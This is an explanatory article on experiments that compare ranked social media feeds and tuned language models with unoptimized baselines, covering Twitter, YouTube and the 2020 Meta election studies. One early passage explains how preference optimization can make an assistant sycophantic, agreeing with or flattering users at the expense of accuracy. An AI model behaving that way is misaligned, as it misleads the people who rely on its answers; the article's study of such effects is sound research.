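# Comparing optimized systems with unoptimized baselines: experiments on social media feeds and AI assistants

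## What a comparison with an unoptimized baseline measures

Social media companies usually rank the posts they show people, largely by predicting what each user will react to. Researchers can study how the ranking affects people by switching it off for a randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with users who kept it. The Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes a large trial of this kind. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feed to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

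The swap measures how replacing the ranking with time order, while keeping the rest of the platform the same, changes these users' time on the platform, the posts they see and their political attitudes. It cannot show whether social media is good or bad for people, because both groups kept using it. It also cannot show what politics would look like if nobody had ever had a ranked feed.

The same kind of comparison works for any optimizer, meaning any process that adjusts a system to score higher on a chosen objective. The unoptimized baseline is a version of the system without that adjustment. It is simpler than the optimized system but not necessarily neutral. The usual baseline for a feed is to show posts in time order, and an obvious candidate for an AI assistant is the same language model at an earlier stage of training.

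### How feeds and language models get optimized

Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who once worked on Facebook's feed, explained the standard recipe for engagement-based ranking to a US Senate subcommittee. A company cares about things like how many days a month a user logs in, according to Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*. It cannot easily optimize these directly, since they belong to users and not to posts, and a mere 100 posts have more than 10^156 possible orderings. So the company scores each post separately. A statistical model, trained on records of what people did with earlier posts, predicts how likely this viewer is to like the post, comment on it, hide it and so on. The score adds up the predictions, each with its own weight:

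score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

Unwelcome actions such as hiding get negative weights, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Companies often pick the weights by trying different ones on random groups of users. The code that X (2026) released in May calculates scores the same way, using 15 predicted actions.

A feed's ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each predicted action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, and that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026. In an invented example, a pleasant photo has a 30% chance of a like, 3% of a retweet and 1% of a reply, while an argumentative post has chances of 6%, 1% and 3%. Under the old weights the photo scores 0.315 and the argumentative post 0.445,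 so the argumentative post ranks first. If only the reply weight changes to 5.0, the photo ranks first, with 0.23 to 0.19. An experiment on "the X algorithm" in 2023 and another in late 2026 would therefore test different optimizers.

Developers optimize a language model in stages. They first train a base model solely to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. When given a question, a base model may answer it or produce more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example responses so that it behaves like an assistant. In preference optimization, people (or a model of their judgments) compare responses to the same request, and developers adjust the language model to make the preferred kind more likely. A "tuned model" is one that has gone through either or both of these later stages.

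Approval plays about the same role in preference optimization as engagement does in a feed, and optimizing for it raises a similar concern. If the people comparing responses tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Comparing the tuned model with the base model is a way to look for such effects, though the base model was itself optimized to predict text.

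### The effect and the coin flip

Suppose the outcome of interest is a person's hostility toward the other political party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person has two possible scores: Y(optimized), the score after some weeks with the optimized system, and Y(baseline), the score after the same weeks with the baseline. The effect is the average, across people, of the difference:

effect = average of [Y(optimized) − Y(baseline)]

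Researchers see only one of the two scores for each person, because they can't observe the same person over the same weeks under both feeds. Comparing people who chose a chronological feed with people who didn't won't fix this. Those who chose it may follow more news or have less patience for quarrels, so the two groups' scores could differ whichever feed they used.

Random assignment avoids this problem. When a coin flip decides who gets which system, the two groups differ only by chance in age, party loyalty, temper and everything that nobody measured. The optimized group's average score is then a fair estimate of what everyone in the study would have averaged under the optimized system. The baseline group's average gives the same kind of estimate for the baseline, and the difference between the two averages estimates the effect.

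Some users switch back to their old feed during the experiment. The intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as originally assigned, regardless of who switched. If the group assigned to the ranked feed averages 53 on the hostility scale and the group assigned to the chronological feed averages 50, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points.

Now suppose that 90% of the first group really use the ranked feed, and so do 15% of the second group, who switched back. The gap in actual use is 75 percentage points. If nobody does the reverse of what the researchers asked, then 15% of people would use the ranked feed regardless, 10% would avoid it regardless, and the remaining 75% are compliers, who use whichever feed they get. Assignment changed nothing for the other 25%, so the compliers must account for the whole 3-point average:

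3 = 0.75 × (effect on compliers), so the effect on compliers = 3 / 0.75 = 4 points

The division assumes that assignment affects people only through the feed they use. If the notice announcing the new feed annoyed people, the 4 would be wrong. The division also treats use as all or nothing, which is inaccurate for someone who has a chronological feed in the browser and a ranked one on the phone. A company or regulator thinking about changing the default would want the 3, because real users will switch back too. Someone asking what the ranked feed does to the people who read it would want the 4, though it describes only compliers. Users who insist on their ranked feed might react differently, and the trial doesn't measure the feed's effect on them.

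The comparison also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own assignment, which is often untrue on social networks. If a user with a ranked feed reshares an angry post and it appears in a friend's chronological feed, the user's assignment has affected the friend's outcome. Statisticians call this interference, and it can make the difference between the groups a poor estimate of the system's effect.

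### Reading the result

An effect of 3 points on a 100-point scale is hard to compare with an effect of 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If the SD of the hostility scores is 20, the 3-point effect is 0.15 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. A weakness of this unit is that the same 3 points look bigger in a sample of very similar people, because the SD is small.

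Studies like these also measure many outcomes at once, so some differences can appear by chance. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one on 26 outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 26 outcomes with no real effect would still produce 1.3 false positives on average. The researchers corrected for this and preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. One of their five hypotheses failed. They expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, but readers reported more of all four emotions. Preregistration makes it hard to omit a failed hypothesis like this or reword it afterwards as a success.

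"No significant difference" can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect it. Readers need the confidence interval to tell which. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. For two groups of n people each, it extends roughly 2 × √(2/n) SD on either side of the estimate. With 200 people per group, that is 0.2 SD each way, so even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with the 0.15 SD effect in the example. With 20,000 people per group, the margin is 0.02 SD, and an estimate of zero would rule out nearly all effects large enough to matter.

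Effects on attitudes are likely to be small. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarize a workshop of researchers and staff from seven large platforms. They conclude that ranking changes seldom change measures like polarization or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Ranking may still have smaller effects on them.

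### What the optimizer selects, what it does to users, what it does to everyone

People often run together three questions about an optimizer, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to the others.

The optimizer's selection is the easiest thing to study. Milli and colleagues collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and, at the same moment, the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. Given the accounts that the user follows, any difference between the two sets is due to the ranking. But such a snapshot doesn't even show what the user would see a few months later. Eckles gives the example of a relative who posts constantly about politics the user dislikes, and occasionally about family and fishing. The ranked feed hides most of the political posts, which looks like a filter bubble. Under time order, the user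 would see many more of them, might well unfollow the relative, and could end up seeing fewer opposing views than before.

To measure the optimizer's effect on individual users, researchers have to change people's feeds and wait, sometimes for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test that removed some of the terms for content quality from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active, so a one-month test would have got the sign of the long-term effect wrong. This is why platforms keep holdback groups, random groups of users who stay off a new system for months or years. Twitter kept one on a chronological feed from 2016, and its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Even a long trial can miss some effects if it only turns the ranking off, because earlier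 exposure may already have shaped users' views, as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out.

The effect on a whole population is even harder to measure. Politicians and their social media staff have adapted their posts to the current ranking, and they would adapt them again if every feed became chronological. Eckles would not be surprised if such responses made key results from the experiments vanish or reverse. A trial on 1% of users gives posters almost no reason to respond. A trial on half of users might, but people in the two halves would still interact, so the new system would also affect the comparison group, as *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) warns. Outside researchers are even more limited. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to reorder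 people's feeds with a browser extension and without the platform's help, but notes that this method cannot change the experience of entire groups together, which would be necessary to measure a population's new equilibrium.

Simulation is one substitute. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to five years of Italian political Twitter and then gave every simulated user a chronological feed. In the simulation, attention spread over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. A trial on individuals isn't designed to detect either change. But the model treats the posts of politicians and news outlets as fixed, so it leaves out how they might adapt to the new feed, which is what worries Eckles.

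### Compared with what?

Every effect is relative to a baseline, and Stray and colleagues argue that no baseline is the correct or neutral one. The main candidates answer different questions:

| Baseline | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| No use of the platform | What having the product at all does |
| Time order | What the ranking adds to the user's choice of accounts |
| Random order | What any deliberate ordering adds to the same pool of posts |
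| An earlier version | What the latest changes did |
| Another objective | What pursuing one goal does compared with pursuing the other |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hostility averages 53 with today's ranked feed, 50 with time order, 48 with no social media and 55 with last year's ranking. Today's feed then raises hostility by 3 points compared with time order and by 5 compared with no social media, but lowers it by 2 compared with last year's ranking. A critic and a company spokesman could each cite a sound experiment and disagree about whether the feed makes people more hostile.

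Real studies use different baselines. Before the 2012 US election, Facebook raised the ranking of established news outlets for more than a million Americans, and a preliminary analysis found gains in political knowledge and turnout. As Eckles notes, the comparison was with Facebook's ordinary ranking, so we can infer little from the result about a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from tweets that users said they wanted to see, which allows a comparison between two objectives. *Yourfeed* (2022), a system for running feed experiments, offers random order as a control. An assistant can be compared with no assistant, the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, last year's release, or a model tuned toward something other than approval.

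Time order, the most popular baseline for feeds, is itself biased toward people who post a lot. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, of which ten post 15 times a day and the other ninety post twice. The ten supply 150 of the day's 330 posts, or 45%, though nobody has judged them worth reading. For *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) ran eight test accounts on Twitter for a month in early 2020. On average, the top ten accounts supplied 45% of the tweets in the chronological feeds and 21% in the ranked ones. The sample was small, but sources were more varied under ranking for all eight accounts.

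Ranking can still concentrate attention on a few accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) counted how many of 376 users in Milli's data each account reached. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones, and exposure overall was about twice as centralized under ranking. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a ranked feed can draw on more accounts for each reader while showing many readers the same few popular ones.

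A chronological feed also reflects past ranking and recommendations, because they influenced whom people follow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, Lum and Lazovich simulated 100 accounts with identical interests and let the ranking favor some of them for 50 rounds, while users followed some of the accounts they saw. They then compared the favored accounts' reach with what it would be in a chronological feed. When the favoritism continued at a low level, the ranking appeared to disadvantage those accounts, because the chronological baseline included the followers they had gained from earlier favoritism.

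The chronological feeds in platform experiments are rarely purely chronological. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they typically keep some filters for content quality and some rules for variety, while the ranked feeds use many factors besides predicted engagement. A difference between the two feeds therefore need not come from the engagement predictions.

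## What the ranked feed shows that the baseline does not

The easiest way to compare a ranked feed with its baseline is to look at the posts in each. This doesn't require asking anyone about their political views, and the platform already has most of the records. It is harder to find out what users of the ranked feed would have seen without it. Twitter could estimate this from a random group of users who never got the ranked feed. Other researchers collected both feeds for the same user at the same moment. On YouTube, researchers had automated accounts copy a real viewer's choices and then follow the recommendations.

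### Twitter's holdback group

When Twitter began ranking its home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compares this holdback group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. The analysis covers April to August 2020, and the holdback group included nearly two million accounts active on a typical day. All six researchers worked for Twitter, one as a paid consultant.

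The assignment affected only the home feed. Holdback users still got personalized trends, search results, notifications and follow suggestions, so Huszár and colleagues caution against describing them as free of algorithmic recommendations. Some users in the ranked group temporarily switched to newest-first, but the researchers still counted them as ranked users, which makes this an intention-to-treat comparison.

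The study's main measure is the amplification ratio. Take any set of tweets, such as everything that one party's politicians wrote. Let R be the number of people in the ranked group who encountered at least one of those tweets on a given day, and C the number in the holdback group who did. A person "encounters" a tweet when at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. Then:

amplification = [(R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1] × 100%

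The 4 is there because the ranked group is four times as large. The small additions keep the ratio defined on days when nobody in the holdback group saw the tweets.

Suppose a country has 400,000 users in the ranked group and 100,000 in the holdback group. One day, 24,000 users in the ranked group and 3,000 in the holdback group see at least one tweet from a party. The amplification is 24,001 / 12,004 − 1, or 99.9%, so the party reaches about twice as large a share of people under ranking. A value of 0% would mean equal reach, and −50% would mean half the reach under ranking. Someone who sees ten of the party's tweets counts the same as someone who sees one.

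Huszár and colleagues applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, in some cases to more than three times the baseline. Part of the gain probably comes from tweets the ranked feed adds from accounts the user doesn't follow. In Canada the amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party also gained more than the main left-wing party in the United States, Japan, France and Spain, but the difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Leaving out prime ministers and other top officials made little difference to the results.

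The pattern doesn't extend to the far left and far right, whose parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country. Ranking also didn't consistently favor governments or oppositions, since the British Conservatives were in power and the Canadian Conservatives were not.

### Why parties differ when politicians do not

Huszár and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each politician. Some had an amplification of up to 400%, while others reached fewer people under ranking than under time order. But they found no statistically significant association between a politician's party and amplification. This seems to contradict the party results, but both can be true because politicians share audiences.

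Suppose two parties have two politicians each. Each politician reaches 100 people under time order and, after adjusting for the size of the groups, 200 under ranking, so each has an amplification of 100%. In party A, both politicians reach the same 100 people under time order but entirely different people under ranking. The party's combined reach goes from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. In party B, the politicians reach entirely different people under time order but have 100 people in common under ranking. The party's combined reach goes from 200 to 300, an amplification of 50%.

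The two calculations also weight politicians differently. A few very active politicians with large audiences can dominate a party's figure, while the comparison of individuals counts a backbencher as much as a party leader. The party figure is therefore better for judging whether ranking puts more citizens in contact with one party. The individual figures are better for judging whether Twitter favors a typical conservative politician over a typical liberal one, and they don't show that it does.

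The results for news depend on who labels the outlets. Using bias ratings from the company AllSides, the researchers found that ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. Using ratings from another company, Ad Fontes Media, they found that ranking amplified the partisan left relatively little, by 10.5%, and that most of the other categories did not differ substantially from one another. The two companies disagree most about which left-leaning outlets are partisan.

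### A baseline that helped to shape the ranking

Huszár and colleagues warn that Twitter had used differences between the same two groups to improve its ranking. The company routinely checked its ranking models' predictions against the holdback users' data and used the results to help decide which features to launch, though it didn't train the models on that data. If Twitter dropped a feature because of such a check, the ranking in 2020 differed from what it would have been without the experiment. The amplification figures therefore describe the ranking in one summer, after four years of changes that partly depended on the comparison.

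The two groups also had those four years to follow different accounts, so the ratio combines what the ranking selected on a given day with how it had changed which accounts people followed. Huszár and colleagues expect that interference between the groups made the differences look smaller.

### Two feeds for the same reader

Collecting both feeds from the same user avoids comparing people with different follow lists. Milli and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered the page while it copied the ten ranked tweets, so the user couldn't read them. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

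Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the writer was, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility toward the opposite political side and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Many users took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds. The researchers averaged each user's answers for each feed, took the difference between the two averages, and then averaged these differences across users.

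The largest difference was in anger. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the chronological feed, and political tweets expressed 0.75 SD more. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility between political sides was 0.24 SD higher in the ranked feed. Readers also felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and 0.08 SD better about their own after reading it.

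The 0.17 SD difference is a small shift on the original scale, which ran from −2 ("much worse") to +2 ("much better"). The average was about −0.11 for the chronological feed and −0.15 for the ranked one. Nonpolitical tweets count as zero, which pulls both averages toward zero. Among political tweets, the share that left readers feeling "much worse" about the other side was 12% in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked one.

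The ranked feed contained about as many political tweets as the chronological one, but they were of a different kind. For left-leaning users, the share of political tweets that leaned right doubled, from 8% in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one. For right-leaning users, the share that leaned left was 21% in both feeds. "Filter bubble" is therefore a poor description of what these users got, because the ranked feed showed them at least as much of the other side, along with more hostility.

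Some caution is warranted because participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, when they would normally scroll past many. But the results don't depend entirely on how partisan readers interpret a tweet. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the writers' emotions and the political content, and the results were similar.

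### What users choose and what the ranking exploits

Users may still have wanted the tweets that the ranking showed them. For example, someone who follows a sharp-tongued columnist may most enjoy the angry tweets, which a chronological feed doesn't prioritize. To study this, Milli and colleagues distinguished revealed preferences, inferred from what people click on or spend time with, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. For each tweet, they asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

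Users' answers slightly favored the ranked feed for tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but favored the chronological feed for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Users said they didn't want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking served users' revealed preferences well, but for political tweets it matched their stated preferences less well than chronological order did.

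The researchers built a third feed for each user from the tweets already collected. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the feed, with ties broken at random. The chronological feed reflects the user's choice of accounts, and the third feed adds the user's choice of individual tweets. If the ranked feed were angrier only because users want angry tweets from the people they follow, the third feed should be about as angry as the ranked feed.

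| Difference from the chronological feed, in SD | Ranked feed | Feed built from stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Readers' feelings toward the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Readers' feelings toward their own side | +0.08 | +0.09 |

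The third feed was much less angry than the ranked one. On a rough reading, users' stated wishes account for about a quarter of the extra anger and a fifth of the extra hostility. The rest may be what Milli and colleagues call exploitation, where a ranking responds to quick reactions that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

But the third feed did little to improve how users felt about the other side, and its difference from the ranked feed was not statistically significant. Users had mostly screened out tweets from the other side, including attacks on their own side, while attacks by their own side stayed about as common as in the ranked feed. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore be more one-sided.

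The researchers then made a small change to the rule. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the new rule broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility. The new feed satisfied stated preferences just as well, and its hostility fell to 0.25 SD below that of the chronological feed. Many feeds are compatible with what people say they want, and some are far less hostile than others.

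The third feed's value as evidence of exploitation depends on how far we trust people's survey answers. Someone might enjoy political fights but be reluctant to admit it, in which case their clicks would reflect their preferences more accurately than their answers. Economists have traditionally given priority to revealed preferences for reasons like this. The pool of tweets was also tiny, at most about twenty per user, and the ranking had already picked half of them. With a larger pool, users might have chosen civil tweets from the other side that weren't available here. I think the safest reading is that the political tweets people engage with differ from the ones they say they want, and that the ranking follows engagement.

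### Who gains from the ranking

The holdback data couldn't explain why right-wing parties gained more. In its statement on the results, Twitter called the reasons a significantly harder question, because amplification comes from both people's behavior and the system's design. Efstratiou and colleagues studied this question using their counts of how many of Milli's participants each account reached. They had balanced the sample by matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

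They found the same tilt as Huszár and colleagues. Right-leaning accounts gained reach in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts lost it, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The researchers then used a regression on 2,667 accounts to see which traits were associated with a gain. Accounts gained more if they posted tweets that stirred up conflict, or if Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, had replied to or retweeted them. Right-leaning accounts posted more of these tweets, and Musk had interacted with 99 of the accounts, about twice as many as expected by chance. With these and other traits held constant, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage.

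This fits a ranking that rewards provocation and closeness to Musk rather than conservative views, but it doesn't settle the matter. Left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones in the regression. And if Musk's attention helped conservative accounts gain reach, holding it constant removes part of the advantage that the regression was meant to explain. Efstratiou and colleagues say that their findings are not necessarily causal.

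Audits with automated accounts had similar results. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) collected both feeds twice a day around the 2022 midterm elections and found a small but consistent tilt toward right-leaning writers. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) found that X showed new accounts a right-leaning selection by default during the 2024 presidential campaign.

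These audits define "amplification" differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Ye and colleagues don't use a chronological feed. They compare how often an account appears in the feeds of left- or right-leaning test accounts with how often it appears in the feeds of politically balanced test accounts. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compares the tweets displayed on a user's screen with all the tweets published by the accounts that the user follows. If the screen displayed 10% of all those tweets but 15% of the tweets from one group of accounts, that group's amplification is 50%.

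### Bots that stand in for viewers

YouTube's recommendations need a different baseline. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used what real people had watched. They chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, mostly from heavy viewers of far-right channels. Such viewers are rare and seldom volunteer for studies, but they are the people critics of YouTube worry about.

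For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three ignored the person and followed a rule. One always took the top recommendation beside the current video, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated:

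preference = partisanship of the real person's path − partisanship of the recommended path

A positive number means the person watched more partisan videos than they would have by following the recommendations alone. The average was positive for all three rules. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from beside the video, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

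These results are evidence against the claim that YouTube leads passive viewers toward ever more extreme videos, at least since the company changed its recommendations in 2019. They are weaker evidence about viewers who choose for themselves, because a bot that picks at random can't show what happens when a sympathetic viewer clicks on the one far-right video among fifteen recommendations. YouTube also influenced the real person's path, since that person was using a site full of recommendations. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues can't rule out that a slower experiment would produce different results.

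The YouTube and Twitter findings could both be true of the same platform because they use different baselines. Twitter's ranking selected more partisan tweets than time order did. The YouTube comparison was with the choices of people who were already watching partisan videos, and the recommendations were less partisan than those choices.

### From exposure to belief

Differences in exposure matter even if nobody changes their mind. If ranking multiplies one party's reach by 2.67 and another's by 1.43, the first party has an advantage, and a newspaper that loses half its readers to the ranking has reason to complain. A well-designed exposure study can be enough to answer questions about fair access to an audience.

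Effects on beliefs are harder to infer. In Milli's data, hostile political tweets made up 8.5% of what users saw in the chronological feed and 11.6% in the ranked one, a difference of about three per hundred tweets. To estimate how this changes someone's politics, one would need to know whether the person normally reads those tweets, whether the tweets persuade or merely annoy them, and whether the effect lasts until the next day. The effect could be tiny because the person has already seen many similar tweets, or larger than the average suggests because one memorable tweet accounts for most of it.

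Immediately after readers saw a tweet, Milli asked how it made them feel about people on the left or right. The answers don't fill this gap, because someone can answer "worse" to an infuriating tweet and have the same opinion of the other party a week later.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments on a copy of YouTube, in which just under 9,000 people chose videos from recommendations that were more partisan for some than for others. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term polarizing effect on attitudes toward the two political issues studied. The experiments can't exclude slow effects or effects on a small group of vulnerable viewers. The trials on Facebook, Instagram and X could look for slower effects because they assigned people to different feeds for weeks and then asked about their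 politics without referring to any particular post.

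## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, the company now called Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and picked 15 colleagues, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). The academics and Meta's researchers changed what consenting users saw for weeks or months and surveyed them about politics before and after the vote. One trial replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Others removed reshared posts, showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or paid people to stop using the platform.

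### The chronological-feed trial

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, was the lead author of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), the paper on the chronological-feed trial. The project recruited people with survey invitations at the top of their feeds in August and September 2020. Iyer reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) that 193,880 adults on Facebook agreed to take part, about 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Each trial used part of this pool. The chronological-feed trial had about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

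From 24 September to 23 December, a random group on each platform got a chronological feed, and the control group kept the default ranking. The project invited participants to five surveys, two before the change and three during it, with the last two after Election Day. Some participants also let the researchers track their use of other apps and websites.

The volunteers were unusually heavy users. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user. To estimate how the change would affect American users in general, the researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled users who were underrepresented in the sample, based on predicted ideology, number of friends, political pages followed and days active. The weighted results are more relevant to that broader population but less precise.

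The academics had final say over the analysis and the text, and took no money from Meta. They filed their analysis plan before the data became available. They expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization, political knowledge and political participation.

### What users saw and how long they stayed

People with a chronological feed spent 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram. Before he saw the results, Eckles had guessed a decline of 8% for Facebook, based partly on a leaked report on an earlier company test. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023), he suggests that the decline can grow over a longer trial, because someone who logs in less posts less, gets fewer likes and comments, and then has even less reason to log in.

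People with a chronological feed moved some of their time to competitors. Over the whole study, Iyer reports, they spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok (a 36% increase) and 5.63 more hours on YouTube (a 20% increase). That is only about one and a half more minutes a day on TikTok and four more on YouTube.

The chronological feeds also changed which posts people saw. On Facebook, political content made up 13.5% of what the control group saw and about two percentage points more in the chronological feed. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, from a base of 2.6%, while uncivil content fell by almost half. On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content also rose, but by less than half a percentage point each. Facebook's ranking therefore reduced untrustworthy content but nearly doubled uncivil content, two effects that critics of ranked feeds would judge very differently.

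The chronological feed reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences rose correspondingly. The drop in like-minded posts seems to be mild evidence that ranking favors like-minded content, but most of that content is not political. Using a result from the trial's supplement, Messing (2023) points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that when only political posts are counted, the ranked feed showed people less from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did.

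### What happened to attitudes

The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other) or issue polarization (the corresponding gap in opinions on policy) on either platform. The table gives the weighted estimates. A positive number means the chronological feed raised the outcome.

| Effect of the chronological feed, in SD (95% interval) | Facebook | Instagram |
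|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | +0.02 (−0.01 to 0.04) | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
| Issue polarization | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.01) | +0.02 (−0.01 to 0.06) |
| News knowledge | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.03) | +0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) |

The researchers found no significant effect on turnout either, although people with a chronological feed did less politically on the platforms themselves.

The result for news knowledge depends on the weighting. Without weights, the chronological feed lowered Facebook participants' news knowledge by 0.035 SD, with an interval from −0.061 to −0.008. So the people in the trial probably learned a little less about the news, but it is unclear whether typical users would have.

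These intervals rule out effects as large as people often have in mind when they blame the ranking for political hatred. If the SD of a 100-point hostility scale is 20 points, 0.06 SD is 1.2 points, so a three-month switch to chronological order did not make Facebook users even two points less hostile.

The experiments don't rule out effects that would matter over decades. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that the deactivation researchers cite. Three months of that growth is about 0.005 SD. If feed ranking had caused all of that growth, and switching it off had stopped the growth at once, the trial would still have found no significant effect. Eckles had predicted effects of 0.02 SD or less on every survey outcome and expected the experiments to lack the statistical power to detect them.

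Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, takes this argument further in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* Cunningham puts the effects of the project's feed experiments at under 0.03 SD, while national polarization grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years. But the experiments changed each participant's feed only briefly and left the feeds of friends and family unchanged. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times larger than such trials measure. If that is right, the results are compatible with social media having caused the entire rise.

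Cunningham doesn't believe that it did, for reasons unrelated to these trials. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries with the same platforms haven't had a similar rise. The multiplier of 10 or 20 is a judgment, and nobody has measured it. But even without that number, an effect too small to see in three months could be large after fifteen years if it accumulates.

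The null result has other possible explanations. Earlier exposure to ranked feeds may have had a lasting effect. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that the researchers who ran a later trial on X suspected this. General attitude questions may also be a poor way to measure a feed's effects. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which big ranking changes had no measurable effect on well-being or on how meaningful people found their time on the platform. The company's researchers suggested asking people about specific experiences with content instead.

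### Two changes in one swap

The chronological feed changed the mix of posts and also the amount that people consumed. Some rough arithmetic shows how much this matters. A typical participant with the normal Facebook feed saw 267 posts a day. If the number of posts fell in line with time spent, someone with a chronological feed saw about 211. Applying the shares for each feed gives:

| Posts seen per day | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
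|---|---|---|
| All posts | 267 | 211 |
| Political | 36 | 33 |
| Untrustworthy sources | 7 | 9 |
| Uncivil | 8 | 4 |

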